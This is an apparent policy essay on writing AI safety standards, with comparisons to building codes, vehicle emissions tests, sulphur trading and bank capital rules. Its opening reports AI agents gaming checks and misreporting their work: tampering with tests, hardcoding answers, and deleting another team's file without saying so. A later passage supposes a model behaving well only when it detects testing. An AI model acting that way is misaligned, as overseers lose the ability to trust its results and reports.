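Gray Swan's tracker, which went online on 1 December 2026, includes one of the more developed public measures of misbehaviour by AI agents. It counts cases of reward hacking, where an agent satisfies a task's checks while defeating its purpose. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers straight into their code or tamper with the tests. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

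Gray Swan has run 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The scores vary enormously:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
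| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A regulator could use a test like this to set a coarse limit. A ceiling of 25% would separate the models at the bottom of the table from those at the top, and would let each developer choose how to stay under it. The results also show that low rates are achievable, which is useful to know before setting a threshold.

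A ceiling of 5% would be much harder to defend. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate on such tasks could be above or below the ceiling. The model would pass if the law applied the ceiling to the measured score, but fail if the whole interval had to be below 5%. A clause that sets a numerical ceiling has to specify which rule applies, and a drafter who wants real assurance should choose the interval and pay for a larger test.

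Repeating each scenario more often would help only a little, because the number of scenarios matters more. Even if an agent never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios, a tester could conclude only that it is prone to cheat in fewer than about 11% of such scenarios. The score is also an average, like China's pass rate, so an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score only 4%. A standard could deal with this by also setting a maximum score for each scenario.

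A law that limited cheating would need to define it as carefully as it set the limit. UK AISI counts any action that is prohibited or outside the task's permitted scope as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that on UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Nobody can rank those models against the ones Gray Swan tested, because the tasks, models and definitions all differ. A law that forbade cheating in more than 10% of runs would therefore mean little unless it named a test.

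A legal threshold would also give developers more reason to work out what the hidden scenarios look like and train for them, so the tester would have to keep writing new ones. Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A government would have to decide whether it could accept those sales by a company whose scores could keep products off the market.

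### Leaking walls and cheating cars

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced differing local building rules with a national code that specified required results. Walls and roofs had to keep out water that could damage the building, and the main structure had to last at least 50 years, but the code did not prescribe how to achieve this. An inspector therefore had to judge, before anyone moved in, whether a new kind of wall would stay sound for decades.

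During the 1990s many builders began using smooth, plaster-like cladding with no drainage gap behind it, often on houses with complicated shapes and little roof overhang. Rain got in around windows and joints and stayed behind the cladding. Late in the decade the official list of accepted solutions also began to allow frames of untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet. The Act had let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve buildings, which gave the certifiers a reason not to be too strict with the builders who hired them.

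In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May had put much of the blame for the crisis on weak accountability. The code gave builders discretion without making anyone clearly answerable for how they used it.

The Building Act 2004 kept the performance-based code but changed the oversight of building work. A government department replaced the old building authority, councils needed accreditation before they could approve plans, and the Act introduced licences for builders and designers. Officials also tightened the accepted solutions to require treated framing and, on riskier designs, a drained gap behind the cladding.

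A company can evade a performance standard even when instruments can measure the outcome precisely, as they can for the American limit on nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust. Regulators measured these emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the pattern from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide before it admitted the deception in September 2015.

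Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by putting portable instruments in a few diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Law of the Test* (2017), stress that a performance standard binds a company to the test result, which may differ from the result the public wants. They also show that American regulators had seen the trick before. In 1998 the government settled with seven truck-engine makers whose engines did well in the test but polluted more on the motorway.

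Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception deliberately, but an AI model might learn a similar one in training without anyone intending it, if it is rewarded for behaving well when it can detect that someone is checking. Since 2017, the European Union has tested new car models on the road as well as in the laboratory. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to check samples of a model's behaviour in ordinary use, which raises privacy questions but gives the model fewer signs that it is being checked.

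### Whether prescriptive rules would have done better

Defenders of performance standards can point to similar failures under prescriptive rules. In the 1980s and 1990s, builders in coastal British Columbia, working under a largely prescriptive building code, put up thousands of flats whose sealed walls trapped rain much as New Zealand's did. Estimates of the damage run to about C$4 billion. The detailed British rules that the Robens committee criticised also failed to cover most construction accidents. A company can follow every rule and still have people get hurt, then use its compliance as an excuse.

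Prescriptive rules can also steer effort away from better solutions. Coglianese and Lazer observe that companies required to buy a particular pollution control may come to rely on it and neglect process changes that would create less pollution in the first place. Coglianese and Crum give an AI example in which a rule meant to prevent discrimination bans the use of race as a variable. A model can pick up much the same information from postcodes, and the ban may stop a developer from checking for the bias.

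When an outcome is hard to measure, requiring a specific technique works if somebody knows one that prevents the harm, as with guards on power presses. The record does not show that it is safer otherwise, and for frontier AI nobody can yet claim with much confidence to know such a technique. New Zealand's experience also suggests that a free choice of methods does not always produce a variety of them. The law let builders design walls in any way that kept the water out, and thousands of them chose the same cheap cladding.

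## Predicting whether a standard will narrow the methods in use

A standard can allow every safety method and still leave nearly all developers using the same one. This happens when the method listed in the standard is quick and certain to pass, while every other method is slow, expensive or risky for the company. A drafter can estimate the time, expense and risk of each method before publishing a clause, and can count the methods in use afterwards.

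### How a permitted alternative falls out of use

Suppose a standard requires chatbots to refuse dangerous requests reliably. Developers can comply by using RLHF and scoring well on a named benchmark, or by using any other method that is at least as safe. One developer's alternative is a monitor that reads activity inside the network and stops the model when it detects a dangerous plan.

The first extra cost is proving that the method works. A company that uses the listed method hands over its training records and its score. The company with the monitor has to show that the monitor works at least as well as RLHF, so it must build both, agree with the assessor on a fair comparison and perhaps pay outsiders to repeat the tests. The assessor might also hold it to a stricter test than companies that use RLHF have faced, such as ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000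 trials without a failure.

American air pollution law shows how a burden of proof can steer companies towards one technology, even if the law doesn't name it. Amendments passed in 1977 required a company building a large new source of pollution to show that it would use the "best available control technology". *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency tightened this requirement in 1987. Applicants then had to start with the most stringent technology available, and could move to the next most stringent only after showing that the first was technically or economically infeasible.

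Assessors need time to understand evidence for an unlisted method, and frontier developers replace their models within months, so a long review could end after the model has been replaced. A company in a hurry may launch with the listed method, RLHF, and plan to add its own later, but it will have less reason to do so after launch. If the assessor rejects the company's method, the company loses the time and money it has spent and must start again with RLHF.

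Assessors' habits make them more likely to refuse an unfamiliar method. Someone who has approved fifty models trained with RLHF knows what good records look like and where the usual faults are. They may be blamed for approving a strange method that fails, but rarely for refusing one that would have worked. Expertise is also scarce. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US agency that supervises national banks expanded its team of quantitative economists from 31 to 53, partly to check the models that banks use to measure their own risks. *Basel III C* (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014) quotes a Treasury official who thought the effort was a waste of time, in part because the government's modellers had less experience than the banks'. Some banks complained that the extra scrutiny forced them to run two models, one for their own decisions and one for the supervisors.

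A company's lawyers may object to it using its own safety method even if the assessor would not. If the system later hurts someone, a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care will probably ask whether it followed the recognised standard. If the company used its own method instead, it can't simply answer yes, and has to defend the method to people who already know that it failed.

Research money then goes to the accepted method and the accepted test. Developers pay to improve the techniques they use and the scores they have to report, and academics work on benchmarks that other people recognise. The listed method gets better and cheaper while the alternatives do not, so the next company has less to gain from using one of them, and assessors see even fewer unfamiliar methods. A small advantage at the start can grow until the listed method stays in use even after a better one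 appears.

### A simple model of the decision

These costs fit into one inequality. A developer leaves the safe harbour only if

*b* > *v* + *qL*

Here *b* is what the developer gains by using its own method instead of the listed one, *v* is the cost of proving that the method is safe enough, *q* is the probability that the assessor refuses it, and *L* is the developer's loss if that happens. *L* has to include *b*, because a developer whose method is refused never receives that gain.

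The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the monitor would save its developer $10 million compared with RLHF. Proof costs $3 million, including the cost of waiting for an answer. Refusal would cost $25 million, which is the lost $10 million plus $15 million from a late launch. With a 20% chance of refusal, the expected cost of applying is 3 + 0.2 × 25, or $8 million, and the developer applies. With a 30% chance it is $10.5 million, and the developer uses RLHF like everyone else. The break-even chance of refusal is (10 − 3)/25, or 28%. The standard's wording is the same in both cases, so a drafter can't predict the developer's choice from the wording alone.

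Liability can be modeled as a lower *b*, since the developer expects to pay more if something goes wrong. Research funding lowers *b* over time by improving the listed method.

Proving that an alternative method meets the standard costs about as much for a small company as for a large one, but the gain grows with sales. Large developers are therefore more likely to use this route, and a start-up with an original method may be unable to afford the proof. As a result, newcomers may add less variety than hoped.

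The inequality also leaves out the public benefit of variety, so too few developers will leave the safe harbour even if assessors never make a mistake. But a developer may gain from a method because it is cheap and unsafe. Making refusal less likely for every applicant would let those methods in as well, so a drafter should want an assessor who can tell good methods from bad ones.

### Counting the methods in use

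A regulator who wants to know whether a standard has narrowed the field needs a number to compare before and after. The effective number of methods takes into account how evenly developers use them:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Each *s* is the share of the industry that uses one method. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. If *n* methods have equal shares, the effective number is *n*, and it falls towards 1 as one method takes over.

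Suppose two industries each use four methods. In the first, the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Their squares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number of methods is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. In the second, the shares are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Their squares add up to about 0.73, so the effective number is 1/0.73, or about 1.4.

This example combines the measure with the decision model for ten hypothetical developers of equal size, each preferring a different method of its own to the listed one. Switching would gain the first $1 million, the second $2 million and so on up to $10 million, and a late launch would cost any of them $15 million. The table shows how many would leave the safe harbour, again with illustrative figures.

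| Cost of proof | Chance of refusal | Developers who leave | Effective number of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 40% | 0 | 1.0 |
| $3 million | 20% | 3 | 1.9 |
| $1 million | 10% | 8 | 8.3 |

When proof costs less and assessors are more predictable, the number of methods used in this imaginary industry rises from one to more than eight, even though the standard permits the same methods as before. The effect would be smaller in a real industry, because developers would not all prefer different methods.

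Variety is usually better measured by each method's share of use than by its share of companies. If one company serves most of the world's users, a count by company could show plenty of variety while most people depend on a single method. A fall in measured variety after a standard takes effect is, by itself, weak evidence that the standard caused it, because AI developers were converging on cheap methods before anyone regulated them. A comparison with developers the standard doesn't affect would help.

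The main weakness of the effective number is that it treats differently named methods as unrelated. Suppose the methods with 40% and 30% in the example are human feedback and AI feedback, which Dung and Mai judged vulnerable to most of the same conditions. One can allow for this by giving each pair of methods a similarity *z* between 0 (they fail independently) and 1 (they always fail together), and adding 2*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ*z* to the sum for each pair. With a similarity of 0.8 between the two kinds of feedback and 0 for all other pairs, the sum rises from 0.30 to 0.49, and the effective number drops from 3.3 to 2.0. The similarities are hard to estimate, and Dung and Mai's comparison could supply only a first guess.

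### What happened to scrubbers

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. They can reduce these emissions by burning coal with less sulphur or by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust. The United States regulated these emissions in two very different ways within twenty years, which makes the industry a useful test case.

The 1977 amendments required most new coal-burning plants to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust. Plants with very low emissions had to remove only 70%. Formally, the rule set a required result, but even a plant burning the cleanest coal needed a scrubber, because it still had to remove most of the little sulphur dioxide it produced. Congress intended this effect, to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal from the competition of cleaner coal mined elsewhere.

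The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 repealed the 90% rule and created a market in emission allowances. Starting in 1995, the 263 dirtiest utilities needed an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. They could buy and sell allowances and choose how to cut their emissions.

*Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology* (Bellas, 1998) used data on the design, performance and cost of American scrubbers to estimate what determines their cost. It found no significant improvement in the technology over time, although a given unit tended to become cheaper to run as it aged. As Popp points out, the data covered scrubbers installed by 1992 and so included none from the period of trading. The result therefore describes some two decades in which regulators mostly told plants what to achieve and how, and provides little evidence about the market that followed.

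Popp looked at both periods. He combined American patents on sulphur dioxide control from 1900 to 1997 into a yearly stock of knowledge, giving each patent more weight as the industry adopted it and less as it became obsolete. He then tested whether this stock predicted how much sulphur dioxide 180 new scrubbers removed, controlling for the price of low-sulphur coal and the rules each plant faced.

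Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to operate but had practically no effect on how much pollution they removed. Patents from the 1990s lowered operating costs and also increased removal, with one year's worth of patents raising it by about 1.6%. Popp also checked whether the older inventions had been slow to spread, by assuming that a patent has its greatest effect after 17 years instead of four. The older patents still had almost no effect on removal.

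Scrubber performance fits the same pattern. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1977 rule, 44% removed exactly 90% of the sulfur dioxide and only 17% removed more. In the 1990s, 73% of new scrubbers removed at least 95%. Plants gained nothing by exceeding the old rule's target, but in the market they could sell the allowances they saved. Some of the increase may reflect which plants bought scrubbers, since those that chose one when they could have switched to lower-sulfur coal probably had the most to gain from an effective one.

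Patenting was higher under the old rule, before 1990, than afterwards, and trading did not revive it. Popp suggests that low allowance prices and cheap low-sulphur coal, which railway deregulation had made easier to ship, reduced demand for better scrubbers. So a rule that forces everyone to buy one technology can attract a lot of research, but that research goes into meeting the rule more cheaply. If an AI standard required RLHF and a score of 90% on some test, developers would probably look for cheaper ways to score 90%.

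The market widened the range of methods. In 1995, according to estimates that Popp cites, 45.1% of the reductions came from scrubbing and 54.9% from switching fuel, which gives an effective number of 2.0. A rule that made all those plants install scrubbers would have given 1.0. The old rule had applied to new plants, while the market started with the dirtiest ones, so this is only a rough comparison of before and after. The 1990 Act also favoured scrubbers by giving extra allowances to plants whose equipment removed at least 90%.

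Competition seems to have helped the scrubber makers' customers too. *Technological Change for Sulfur Dioxide Scrubbers under Market-Based Regulation* (2005) found that scrubbers installed under the 1990 Act, when they had to compete with other ways of cutting emissions, were cheaper to buy. Much of the improvement happened outside scrubbers, so a regulator who counted only scrubber patents would have missed it. *Pollution saving technological change SO2 cap and trade* (2015) concludes that innovation can be cheap and effective without any general advance in dedicated control equipment.

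### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking regulators gave companies much more freedom over method, but critics still accused the regulators of making banks alike. The rules concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, has set international minimums since 1988. A bank multiplies each asset by a weight for its riskiness, adds up the results and holds capital equal to a percentage of the total, which was 8% before the 2008 crisis. A $1,000 business loan, weighted at 100%, then required $80 of capital, while a $1,000 mortgage, weighted at 50%, required $40.

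In 1996 the Committee let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses, because it did not want fixed rules to discourage them from improving their risk management. Banks needed their supervisor's approval and had to meet conditions on oversight, testing and statistics. The next accord, Basel II, extended the option to loans. The gain *b* was a large cut in required capital. Research published by the Cato Institute found that banks using their own models had lower capital charges and increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. It concluded that the system subsidised larger banks, as one would expect if proof costs about the same for every bank.

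Banks could build their own models, but they all had to report value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example one time in a hundred. The Committee also set common statistical parameters for calculating it. J.P. Morgan had published a method called RiskMetrics in 1994, and McNamara and colleagues report that much of the industry's modelling of market risk was based on it. A bank that wanted to comply could start from the same published method as its rivals.

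In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues warned that this would make crises worse. Banks' models treated market risk as unaffected by what banks do, but prices fall partly because banks sell. If many banks use similar models, a fall in prices makes all the models show higher risk at once, and the banks sell the same assets to get back within their limits. Their sales push prices down further. Each bank may be acting prudently on its own, but none accounts for how its sales affect the others.

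Daníelsson and colleagues gave two examples of traders with similar strategies all selling together. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, after banks and funds that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets rushed to sell them. Before the 1987 stock market crash, many institutions had adopted the same kind of hedging, which failed when they all tried to carry it out at once. Neither example shows that regulation caused the similarity. For evidence of that, the researchers relied on simulations, in which value-at-risk limits stopped the bolder institutions from buying when others had to sell. The limits caused some simulated markets to collapse that would otherwise have survived.

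*Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano, 2019) argues that something like this happened in 2008. Banks needed only $16 of capital for every $1,000 of investment-grade mortgage-backed securities, and on average they held more of these securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds did. When prices fell, value-at-risk calculations led banks with similar holdings to sell at the same time. Romano's earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, makes the general argument that harmonised rules spread regulators' mistakes around the world, and proposes a way for countries to depart from those rules.

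The evidence is suggestive but mixed. Mortgage securities received favourable treatment because of risk weights and credit ratings written into the rules, so the case shows the danger of making all banks use the same measures of risk more than the danger of letting them choose their own models. Romano also accepts that banks may copy each other without encouragement from regulators, since a manager who fails along with everyone else is less likely to be blamed.

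### When supervisors treated variety as a defect

After the crisis, supervisors worried about the opposite problem, that banks' models gave results that varied too much. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gave identical imaginary portfolios to 17 banks in nine jurisdictions and asked each to calculate the risk with its own models. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was between 24% and 30% of the average. For one of these two, McNamara and colleagues report a range of €6.3 million to €19.7 million.

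These figures measure how far apart the models' results were, which seems to contradict the critics who said that banks used the same models, but they don't show whether the models would fail together. Two models can give different estimates of today's risk and still both show a sharp rise tomorrow. If every model relies on recent prices, all of them will react to the same shock, and banks may sell together even though their estimates differ.

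The Basel Committee acknowledged that some diversity was desirable, because identical models could make the financial system less stable. Yet it recommended narrowing banks' choices and making supervisors' approvals more consistent. It did not try to say how much variation would be acceptable or which banks' models were right. It also found that results for one type of model had moved closer together since the previous exercise, and thought this might be partly because supervisors had by then approved all the models in the sample.

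Supervisors had good reason to be suspicious, because a bank saves money when its model produces a low number, and an outsider can hardly tell whether that number comes from a better model or from convenient assumptions. In *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the Basel Committee called the variation "unacceptably wide". It banned internal models for some kinds of asset and for operational risk, which covers losses from events like fines for fraud and system failures. For the rest it introduced an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method.

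Suppose the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give $60 billion. The floor raises the lower figure to $72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank must hold $5.8 billion, compared with $8 billion under the standard method and $4.8 billion under its models alone. In the decision model, the floor caps *b* but does not change the cost of proof or the risk of refusal. A bank can still use its own models, but it has less reason to, and reducing its figure below the floor saves it no more capital.

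In March 2026 the American banking agencies went further, proposing a single approach for the largest banks that would, according to Orrick (2026), eliminate the existing approaches that rely on internal models. In Europe the debate is about whether to loosen the output floor. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a senior French supervisor thinks reviews and repairs of banks' models have already dealt with the variation. That would be a reason to relax the floor, but it wouldn't show that variety is safe, because supervisors' reviews can also make models more alike.

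### Why one metric can widen or narrow the choice

The sulphur dioxide market and the banking rules both scored companies on a single number and let them choose the method. The market led to more than one method, while the banking rules gave banks reasons to behave alike. The results differed because the market's number measured something closer to the harm.

Sulphur dioxide emissions cause the damage that Congress wanted to reduce, so measuring them in tons gives full credit to any method that prevents them. Value at risk is a forecast about only one bank's portfolio, so it may not fall when a bank makes the whole system safer by holding unusual assets so that it won't have to sell when its rivals do. The 1977 rule on scrubbers had a similar flaw, because it measured the percentage of sulphur dioxide removed from the exhaust and gave too little credit for burning cleaner coal.

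An AI standard that scored every model on one benchmark of refusals would probably narrow the range of safety methods, making it more like value at risk than the sulphur market. A developer who made misuse harder by monitoring accounts, or who limited what an agent could do on its own, would not score any higher. Before adopting such a metric, drafters can check whether a real improvement in each main family of safety methods would raise the score.

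## Judging the ISO/IEC management standards and the EU's harmonised standards

ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard that companies can already certify against. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work and contains no safety metric. The European Union decided that this standard was not enough for its AI Act and asked its own standards bodies for another. In October 2026 the new standard, EN 18286, became the first to carry the presumption of conformity under the Act.

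### What ISO/IEC 42001 fixes

The main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation must decide which activities its management system covers and whom they affect (clause 4), make senior managers responsible for an AI policy (5), assess risks and plan how to treat them (6), and provide staff, skills and records (7). It must then carry out the plans (8), audit and review the results (9), and correct what went wrong (10). ISO's standards for quality and information security use the same clause structure, so a company certified to either has already done part of the work.

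Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups, on subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. A company does not have to adopt them all. It assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, including any it has designed itself, and then checks its choice against Annex A to make sure it has not left out anything necessary. It then writes a "statement of applicability", in which it lists the controls it uses and explains why it included them and left others out.

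Most controls require the company to make a decision and write it down. These four come closest to the safety of a model:

| Control | What the company must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Define and document its tests, with criteria for using them | Which tests to run and what score is good enough |
| Data quality | Define requirements for data and make sure the data meet them | What counts as good data |
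| Impact assessment | Set up a process for assessing effects on people and society | How large an effect is acceptable |
| Event logs | Decide when the system keeps logs, at least while it is in use | What to do about the problems they reveal |

A developer that trains its chatbot with human feedback and one that relies on filters could hold the same certificate. A developer with weak tests could also be certified, as long as it had documented them and the auditor accepted its reasons. Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls, is slightly more technical. For example, it suggests that companies consider whether test data represent the intended use. But no control specifies how to align a model (make it behave as intended) or how to check whether it is aligned.

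ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is looser still. It adapts ISO's general guidelines on risk management to AI and lists possible objectives and sources of risk. It contains guidance instead of requirements, so nobody can certify a company against it. A developer could learn from it that poor training data is a risk, but would have to find the remedy elsewhere.

### Why the EU did not accept it

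Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ fundamentally from the Act's. A company applying ISO/IEC 42001 manages AI according to its own objectives, although it must consider other people. The Act aims to prevent harm to those people, whatever the company's objectives are.

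Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare the two standards in *EN 18286*, written for BSI, which publishes standards and sells certification. They find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on a strategy for complying with the Act, reporting serious incidents or dealing with the authorities. It has data controls, but a company can choose whether to apply them.

Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard may not leave the provider to make arbitrary decisions, such as picking controls from a list. ISO/IEC 42001's flexibility therefore helped disqualify it.

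### What EN 18286 covers

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, a joint committee for AI standards, in 2021. The committee wrote EN 18286 to match Article 17. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the two bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

Article 17 covers a provider's compliance strategy, design and testing procedures, handling of data and risk, monitoring of systems after sale, incident reports, records and lines of responsibility. JTC 21 had to address all of these in EN 18286. The standard also bears on Article 11, which requires a technical file for each system, because the quality system has to produce and update that file. It does not replace the file or the separate requirements on risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider that follows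 EN 18286 is presumed to meet the requirements on how it manages its work, but it still has to show that the system itself is good enough.

The October 2025 draft, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality also includes what customers expect. The new definition ties the standard closely to the law, but also leaves it vague wherever the law is vague. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and even a provider with an excellent quality system still has to decide what that level is.

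On methods, the draft is quite open. For each essential requirement, the provider selects one or more of four approaches:

- harmonised standards that the Commission has cited
- common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself
- other standards
- other technical specifications or solutions

The drafters illustrate the last of these with a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its own technical solution from a detailed risk assessment. A developer with an unlisted safety method could do the same.

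The four approaches differ in cost, however, because only the first two bring a presumption of conformity. For most high-risk systems listed in the Act, providers assess their own systems whichever approach they take, and the risk of refusal comes later, if a national authority disagrees. Article 43 sets stricter rules for biometric systems. Their providers can do their own assessment only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards in full, and otherwise have to use an outside assessor. In the decision model, this requirement raises the cost of proof and the chance of refusal for any provider that departs from the standards.

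EN 18286 will also have little direct effect on most work to align frontier models, because it is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Developers of general-purpose models come under other duties and the Code.

### Where the other standards stand

The Commission has asked for standards on the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, and all of them are behind schedule. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has given the committee more time by delaying the duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

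| Subject | Draft | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public consultation ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | German public consultation ended on 15 July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Numbering has changed | In development |
| Evaluation of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |

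The row on accuracy and robustness reflects a reorganisation that still seems to be under way. In July 2026, Naderi and colleagues listed robustness and accuracy as the second part of prEN 18229. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, uses that number for transparency, and DIN lists accuracy as a separate project.

By a rough calculation, the new timetable is tight. EN 18286 took about two years from project approval in October 2024 to citation. At the same pace, an accuracy standard begun in August 2026 would be cited in August 2028, eight months after the first high-risk duties start. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, should be ready sooner, since its European consultation began in May 2026 and EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its public consultation.

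In the drafts whose scope is public, the committee mostly specifies problems and criteria instead of techniques. The cybersecurity draft leaves the choice of defence to the provider. The risk management draft requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* states that the draft does not specify acceptable levels. The computer vision draft is the most likely to name a specific test, because it covers evaluation methods. A standard that named a test would let buyers compare products, but it would carry the usual risk of relying on a single benchmark.

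If the duties start before the accuracy standard is ready, providers will have to justify their own tests, perhaps using guidance that the Commission has said it could issue. Several approaches might then become established before the committee chooses one. But large companies will probably establish theirs first, and the committee may copy them.

### Too empty, or too uniform

Critics can make two opposite complaints about management standards. One is that the standards require too little of substance to make anything safer. Under the draft risk management standard, a provider could set a high limit on acceptable risk, meet it, and document that it had done so.

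Some of the better evidence for this complaint comes from people with a commercial interest in the standard. Naderi and colleagues estimated that a company outside the high-risk category could apply about 47% of the clauses in EN 18286 as written and 37% with some reinterpretation. The other 16%, which include the compliance strategy and monitoring after sale, would lose their content because the legal duties behind them would not apply. They warn that the "quality" certified would be close to an "empty statement" without a clear statement of what the certificate covered. Such a certificate on an ordinary chatbot would not mean that anyone had found the chatbot safe.

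For high-risk systems the complaint is too strong. A company that has to record incidents and report the serious ones gives regulators information they would otherwise lack, and its managers will find it harder to say later that they did not know. A quality system can also catch mistakes, such as releasing a model that nobody tested after its last update. These benefits depend on somebody reading the records and acting on them, and neither practice corrects a test that measures the wrong thing.

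The other complaint is that certification will turn flexible standards into one checklist. This could happen under ISO/IEC 42001, where a company that leaves out a control has to give a reason, which the auditor may dispute, while a company that includes it often needs only a document. The cheapest plan is probably to include nearly everything and reuse wording the auditor has accepted before. Consultants who sell templates would spread that wording among their clients. It is unclear how often this happens with AI certificates, since the standard is only three years old, and the argument rests mostly on auditors' incentives.

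EU policy adds to the pressure for uniformity. The Commission reviews harmonised standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance objectively. These criteria are sensible for a legal safe harbour, because two companies that do the same thing should get the same result. They also make it easier to accept a fixed test than a judgement about an unfamiliar method. The draft that lets providers set their own limits on risk may not meet the first criterion, unless the Commission accepts that "objective" limits are not arbitrary.

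Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. This suits EN 18286 poorly, because Article 17 is largely about the company and the standard's October 2025 draft has a clause on competence. For the other standards, it favours testing the system over inspecting the people who built it. That could protect the variety of safety methods if the tests measure harm well, and reduce it if they don't.

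Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that private standards avoid much of this problem. Because companies adopt them voluntarily, different standards can compete, and everyone can learn which practices work. The argument is fairly persuasive for ISO/IEC 42001, since a company can use another framework instead. It applies less well to a standard with legal force. The Commission has cited one standard for Article 17, and a company that uses a different one instead loses the presumption of conformity.

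Both complaints can be true of the same standard, because one is about how much safety it brings and the other is about how similar it makes the companies that follow it. Companies could all produce the same paperwork and still use different safety methods, some of them poor. Identical incident logs do not make models fail in the same way, but identical tests might, because developers will train and select models to pass them. EN 18286 is therefore less of a threat to variety than the accuracy and robustness standards that will accompany it.

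### Who writes the standards

The drafting matters because many of the choices involved are not purely technical. When it opened an inquiry in September 2025, the European Ombudsman's office pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would also have to make broader discretionary choices about how to design and use high-risk systems. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained that the public could not see who was making these choices.

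JTC 21's experts join through their national standards bodies. The committee's online platform shows which body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation, and working documents are confidential. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public consultation, but by then the committee has usually settled the draft's structure.

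Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses the technology industry of dominating the standards bodies. The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire run by the committee's own inclusiveness group. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. The Commission has no official statistics, and "independents" could include consultants with undisclosed clients. It is also hard to tell from a headcount who has time to draft text and attend every meeting.

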